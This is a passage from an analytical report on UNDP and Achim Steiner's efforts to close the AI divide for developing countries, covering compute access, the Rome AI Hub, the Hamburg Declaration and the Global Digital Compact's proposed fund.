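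Adoption has been fast. Nearly 70% of users live in developing countries, so it's hard to argue that AI is passing those countries by, and people there expected to use it much more in UNDP's survey for the 2025 Human Development Report. But developing countries have more than four-fifths of the world's population, and the total includes China and India, so we can't infer much from it about a country like Chad. The economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri, whose work UNDP cites, found that newer technologies reached poor countries sooner, but that the gap in how intensively people used them after they arrived widened. If AI follows that pattern, the gap to watch is the one between two in three and 5%.

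According to Digital Watch, Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the IMF, told the Davos panel that a phone was enough to get health advice, lessons, disaster warnings and news of when to take a crop to market. She did not think it was enough to make AI part of a country's growth, which takes data and computing systems. Ingabire was more hopeful. She cited a Rwandan study forecasting that even basic uses of AI could contribute at least 6% of GDP, more than twice the IMF economists' high-case forecast for low-income countries.

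In June 2026, Google DeepMind reported in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* that eight weeks of teacher-led use of Google's Gemini tutor raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations in a randomised trial. That is more than a year of typical progress, and would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. The trial is direct evidence that AI can help in one of the world's poorest countries. But stronger students gained most, so the tutor may widen gaps within a classroom. It would narrow the gap between countries only if pupils in Sierra Leone gained more than pupils in rich countries, which a trial in one country can't test.

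How people use an AI tutor also matters. The United Nations panel describes an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary students in Türkiye. Practice results improved by 48% with an ordinary chatbot and by 127% with a tutor that gave guided hints. In a later assessment, the students who had relied on the ordinary chatbot underperformed, while the guided tutor reduced the harm.

### Using a model and owning one

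Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, weaken the argument about compute. The best of them are only months behind the best closed models. In early December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, ranked first among open-weight models on one independent index, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). A ministry that runs such a model can keep its data at home, adapt the model to local needs and go on using it whatever the developer decides. The ministry still needs chips to run the model. The United Nations panel also warns that users can remove the safeguards and that the developer can't see or stop misuse.

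Indermit Gill, the World Bank's chief economist, thinks poor countries can benefit from AI without large models or big data centres of their own, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Bank Calls on Developing Countries to Embrace AI for Better Governance* (2026). This seems right for incomes, at least at first, because a clinic gains from accurate triage no matter who wrote the software.

The usual reply is that using a model differs from owning or shaping it. The United Nations panel argues that a country that depends on foreign models and cloud services may lose practical control over safeguards, standards and how well the systems suit local needs. Part of what its firms earn from AI also goes to the few companies that own the chips and the models. This argument is stronger on bargaining power and profits than on whether poor countries gain at all. Gill's colleagues accept some of it. According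 to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), importing AI tools is not enough, and countries must adapt them to their own languages and institutions. The Bank also wants countries to avoid deeper dependence on any single supplier.

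## What remedies did he back, and what became of them?

Steiner backed five kinds of remedy: better policies and business decisions, internet access, national digital systems, shared resources for people building AI, and international commitments. UNDP worked on several itself. By late 2026, it and its partners had given computing time to between 54 and 130 African companies and trained many people. UN officials were still seeking billions for the poorest countries.

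### Policies, companies and the Partnership on AI

At the September 2018 event, according to UNDP, Steiner called for "new and inclusive policy responses" and for business decisions guided by a commitment to end extreme poverty and curb inequality. He named no law, tax or fund, so a government could agree with him without changing its policies. Clare Akamanzi of the Rwanda Development Board gave more concrete examples. According to IISD, she said Rwanda had spent over $1 million on fibre-optic cable to attract private investors. It had also written drone rules with a drone company, then used the drones to deliver blood where roads were poor.

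Sakiko Fukuda-Parr doubted that governments would be free to make such choices. She warned of the "corporate capture" of innovation in technology, agriculture and health. She argued that companies influence trade and investment agreements, which then limit how a country can pursue its own priorities. This was a serious problem for Steiner's appeal, because he was asking companies to make good decisions when they might be helping to write the rules. IISD records no answer from him. Mary Snapp of Microsoft Philanthropies, speaking at the same event, wanted governments and companies to regulate new technologies together.

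UNDP had already decided to work with the companies. On 1 August 2018 it joined the Partnership on AI, a consortium that Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft had founded in 2016. By then the members also included likely critics such as Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch. They aimed to improve public understanding of AI, agree on best practices and discuss its effects on society. UNDP (2018) planned to use its membership to test AI for the Sustainable Development Goals, the targets that UN member states set for 2030, and to expand what worked. Benjamin Kumpf, who led its innovation team, wanted to go beyond ethical guidelines to "designing accountability frameworks". The announcement includes no comment from Steiner. Because best practices are not binding, UNDP could use its membership to raise concerns with the companies but could not force them to act.

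### Internet access and national systems

In 2019 Steiner said that one of the biggest challenges was getting new technologies to the people "left farthest behind". That year UNDP launched a digital strategy that covered its own work and the services it offered to countries. UNDP (2019) listed projects including drone mapping in Mauritius, AI that sorted citizens' feedback in the Philippines, mobile payments in Fijian villages and digital records of vaccine stocks in India. These projects may have made an internet connection more useful to those who had one, but they did little for the people he had just described as offline.

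By 2024 Steiner was asking for investment in digital public infrastructure, such as shared payment systems. UNDP also offered governments two reviews, an AI Landscape Assessment and an AI Readiness Assessment, which can show where a country lacks chips and engineers but don't provide the money for them. In a July 2025 report, UN Secretary-General António Guterres wrote that 59% of member states, and 84% of the least developed countries, had no national AI strategy in 2024 (UN, 2025). Many countries that had one lacked a clear plan for carrying it out. He called the UNDP assessments and similar UN schemes promising, but said they needed more funding, steadier funding and better coordination.

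### The AI Hub for Sustainable Development

In March 2024, ministers from the G7, a group of seven large rich democracies, met in Verona and agreed to work with developing countries on their local AI industries. The main areas were computing power, open and secure data, and skills, according to UNDP's *G7 consensus reached on advancing AI for sustainable development* (2024). Steiner called "bridging the gap between global discussion and local impact" paramount and offered UNDP's Rome Centre as a place to attract public and private investment, but he didn't mention computing power.

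Italy, which held the G7 presidency, saw the resulting AI Hub as part of its Mattei Plan for cooperation with African countries. G7 leaders endorsed the idea in June 2024. A month later, UNDP (2024) and Italy released a design with three foundations: data, "green" computing power and talent. The reasoning is that a model needs African data to work well in African languages, its builders need chips and clean electricity to run it, and skilled people need a reason to stay. UNDP soon added a fourth foundation, the conditions for developing AI responsibly.

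The Hub opened in Rome on 20 June 2025, five days after Steiner left office. Marcos Neto, who directed UNDP's policy bureau, gave the agency's speech. He repeated Steiner's January projection of how little developing countries would gain from AI, and added that Africa had less than 2% of the world's data centre capacity and that only 5% of African AI innovators had the compute they needed (Neto, 2025, *Time for Africa to lead the global AI revolution*).

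UNDP announced 25 partnerships at the launch, involving African start-ups, 14 African partner countries, and Italian, European and other G7 companies. The Hub would offer an online platform with a chatbot to guide entrepreneurs, a programme for companies that needed compute, and another for companies building infrastructure in Africa. UNDP's *G7-Endorsed AI Hub for Sustainable Development Launches in Rome* (2025) describes agreements with Microsoft and the European Commission as committing "significant resources", but gives no amount. A report launched the same day estimated Africa's shortfall in compute investment at $30 billion.

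The compute programme came first. It offered six months of chip time, cloud credits and mentoring to 20 companies with proven products and 100 at an earlier stage, according to UNDP's *AI Hub Compute Accelerator Programme Application* (2025). The Kenyan newspaper The Standard reported in *Kenya, Italy hand 130 African startups keys to AI revolution* that more than 300 applied. Ten infrastructure companies brought the total to 130.

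At a forum in Nairobi in February 2026, UNDP and the Italian computing consortium Cineca announced 1.5 million GPU hours for these companies (UNDP press release, *Nairobi AI Forum 2026 Drives AI Adoption and Impact*, 2026). A GPU (graphics processing unit) is the kind of chip that does most AI work, and a GPU hour is one chip running for one hour. The allocation equals about 170 chips running non-stop for a year or, if split evenly, one chip per company for about 16 months. A small company can do a lot with that, such as adapting an existing model to a local language, but it can't train a large model. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the allocation would be worth about $3 million, or one ten-thousandth of the $30 billion shortfall.

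It isn't clear how many companies have benefited. In June 2026, UNDP's *Africa's AI Builders Go Global* (2026) reported that a first group of 130 start-ups had used Cineca's Leonardo supercomputer and cloud services from Microsoft and Amazon. Less than two weeks later, *One Year of the Hamburg Declaration on Responsible AI* (2026), by UNDP and the German development ministry (BMZ), gave the same 1.5 million hours but only 54 "innovators supported". UNDP hasn't explained the difference. Perhaps 130 companies won places and 54 had made real use of them, since most were at an early stage.

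Some of the companies have working products. Crane AI Labs ran a model on Leonardo that processes Luganda, a language spoken in Uganda, and Chestify AI Labs has used its software to screen the chest X-rays of nearly 50,000 patients. UNDP did not say how much of this the companies could have done without the Hub.

A much larger investment was planned in Nairobi, where UNDP and the African Development Bank began designing the "AI 10 Billion Initiative". It was meant to attract up to $10 billion and create up to 45 million jobs in Africa by 2035. By October, UNDP (2026) gave the figures as 25 million jobs and $1 billion a year for ten years, starting in five countries. It did not explain the lower jobs figure. Even 25 million jobs would mean only $400 of investment per job, so most of them would have to come from other spending or from growth that AI sets off. The two organisations were still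 inviting governments, investors and charities to join.

In September 2026 Italy committed 10 billion Kenyan shillings of its own money, a little under $80 million, to AI infrastructure in 14 African countries, according to Capital FM's *Africa* (2026). The Hub's original list also had 14 countries, but Capital FM didn't mention the Hub, so the money may be for a separate project.

In his last speech to the Executive Board, Steiner had warned about shrinking aid budgets. UNDP's answer is that governments, development banks and private investors already have the capital, and that it only "needs a shared focus". That could work in Kenya or Egypt, but it is harder to believe for the poorest countries. In a 2025 report that sorts countries into five tiers of AI capacity, Guterres wrote that those in the bottom two find it extremely hard to attract private investors or loans, because the returns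 are too low for the risk. Chad, Niger and Burundi were not among the Hub's 14 original partners.

Fukuda-Parr's objection also applies to the Hub. Microsoft and Amazon supply much of its cloud service, and a start-up that builds its product on free credits has to start paying when they run out. UNDP itself made a similar argument in *Africa's AI Moment*, warning that without infrastructure of its own Africa would "continually pay rent" to those who have it. Neto's reply, at the launch, was that the companies had come "not as vendors, but as collaborators". The Hub's programme for African infrastructure builders is a better reply, since it could in time reduce the rent. So far it has mostly produced agreements, including a statement of intent on data centres designed for unreliable power grids.

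Mdlokovana (2026), an Africa specialist at the BRICS+ Consulting Group, saw grounds for "cautious optimism" in the AI 10 Billion Initiative and thought that the Hub, by supporting climate and local-language projects, recognised that AI has to fit African conditions. This seems a fair view of the Hub as a scheme for start-ups, but the Hub is tiny as a remedy for Africa's lack of compute.

### The Hamburg Declaration

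Steiner took part more directly in the Hamburg Declaration on Responsible AI, which UNDP and BMZ prepared and launched at the Hamburg Sustainability Conference on 2 June 2025, two weeks before he left UNDP. The signatories warned that AI without safeguards "may widen inequalities within and between countries", which is nearly what Steiner had said in 2018. They went further than he usually did by calling for fair access to computing power and data, and for ownership of them.

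The general commitments fall under five headings: people, planet, prosperity, peace and partnerships. Signatories promised to respect human rights, make AI more energy-efficient, support local innovation and AI education, guard against misuse, and share data and AI tools where appropriate. None of these promises has a number or a deadline, and the Hamburg Sustainability Conference's *Hamburg Declaration on Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) for the Sustainable Development Goals* (2025) describes them as "not legally binding". At an earlier consultation on the draft, a British delegate had asked what level of commitment the organisers wanted, according to Digital Watch's *Day 0 Event #189 Toward the Hamburg Declaration on Responsible AI*.

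Steiner called the Declaration "a crucial commitment to harnessing AI responsibly" and said that AI's potential remained unrealised for most developing countries, according to the press release in Eco-Business' *Hamburg Declaration on Responsible AI*. On a panel at the conference, he said that governments were "scrambling to regulate" a technology that changed daily and that they needed to learn from one another (quoted in BMZ's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence for the Sustainable Development Goals*).

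The Declaration had 47 signatories at publication and 58 a year later. They include ministries from Germany, France, Italy, Canada, Ireland, Austria, Slovenia and, later, Brazil, along with UN agencies, two African intergovernmental bodies, universities, charities and companies such as Tata Consultancy Services and the German AI developer Aleph Alpha. The United States and China did not sign, nor did OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon or the large Chinese developers. No African government signed in its own name. So the Declaration mostly commits donors and development organisations to what many of them were already doing, and leaves out the countries and companies that control most of the world's compute.

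UNDP argues in *Responsible AI in Action* that the ambition "goes well beyond symbolism" because signatories also set themselves measurable goals, such as training hundreds of thousands of people. Some published individual commitments with target years. One small organisation, Disability Ethical AI, promised two international workshops by 2026 and speaking places for at least five people with disabilities at leading conferences by 2027. Outsiders can check specific promises like these, but not the general ones.

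For the Declaration's first anniversary, in June 2026, UNDP and BMZ collected results from 13 of the 58 signatories, who reported on their own work. The biggest numbers were more than 256,000 people trained in AI skills through FAIR Forward, a German aid programme, and 270,000 children reached by vaccination work that UNICEF supported with AI. The mobile operators' association GSMA reported extending AI to 61 African languages. These projects may well be useful, but FAIR Forward began in 2019, and the figures don't show what signatories did because of the Declaration and what they would have done anyway. The 13 signatories had promised a year earlier to widen access to compute, data and connectivity, and they named it among the most common obstacles.

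### The Global Digital Compact

In September 2024, UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a broader agreement on digital cooperation. An advisory body of experts had just urged the UN to create a global fund "to put a floor under the AI divide", so that every country would have at least some skills, computing power, data and models. Amina Mohammed, the UN's deputy head, said that month that the Compact had taken up many of the experts' recommendations and would support networks to build AI capacity in developing countries (Mohammed, in *Deputy Secretary-General's message to the High-Level Meeting on International Cooperation*).

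Governments agreed to very little on funding, though. They stressed the importance of investment, "particularly from the private sector and philanthropy", and asked the Secretary-General to propose voluntary financing options. The UN's *Objective 5.9*, the page that tracks this promise, lists only one milestone, the delivery of his report. That milestone is marked as completed, so a government can have kept the promise in full without paying anything.

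In his July 2025 report, Guterres proposed a fund that would start with $1 billion to $3 billion and help a group of countries move from the lowest tier of AI capacity to the next within two to four years. Governments and charities would provide most of the money, and large technology platforms could add a voluntary 0.01 to 0.05% of the value of their transactions. To raise $3 billion at the higher rate, the platforms would have to include $6 trillion of transactions. As a precedent, he cited a charge on airline tickets that has raised over $2.5 billion for global health since 2006. In France, at least, that charge is a tax, whereas a company can leave a voluntary scheme at any time.

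Steiner pointed out weaknesses in other people's pledges. In early 2025 a summit in Rwanda resolved to set up a $60 billion AI fund for Africa, and the EU launched €200 billion of AI investment, mostly for use at home. In several cases, he wrote, the organisers had not made clear where the money would come from. Even if the African fund covered all 54 countries on the continent, 48 vulnerable countries elsewhere might get nothing from the recent announcements.

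Company donations again raise the question of corporate capture. Tech Policy Press' *UN reaches consensus on AI now comes the hard part* noted that the UN's own digital office has few secure posts and relies heavily on voluntary funding, and argued that any new fund must guard against conflicts of interest. Guterres had planned for donors, UN agencies and representatives of the recipients to steer the fund, for independent experts to judge proposals, and for contributions and decisions to be public. These rules would limit the influence a company could gain by donating, but they wouldn't address Fukuda-Parr's main worry, which was about trade and investment agreements.

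The Compact did produce institutions, including the scientific panel whose preliminary report came out in July 2026 and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual discussion among governments. Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) called this system "mostly powerless", though it might still set the agenda. The United States doesn't want it to become stronger. In September 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

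The fund is still a proposal. In New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres asked for $3 billion, which he said was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue. He could report only that member states had agreed to form a network for exchanging expertise, according to the United Nations. In November, participants at a summit on AI safety in Barbados again called for more investment in AI capacity in the Global South and proposed that countries share regional pools of GPUs. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) mentions no sums. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to decide whether to keep asking for the money.
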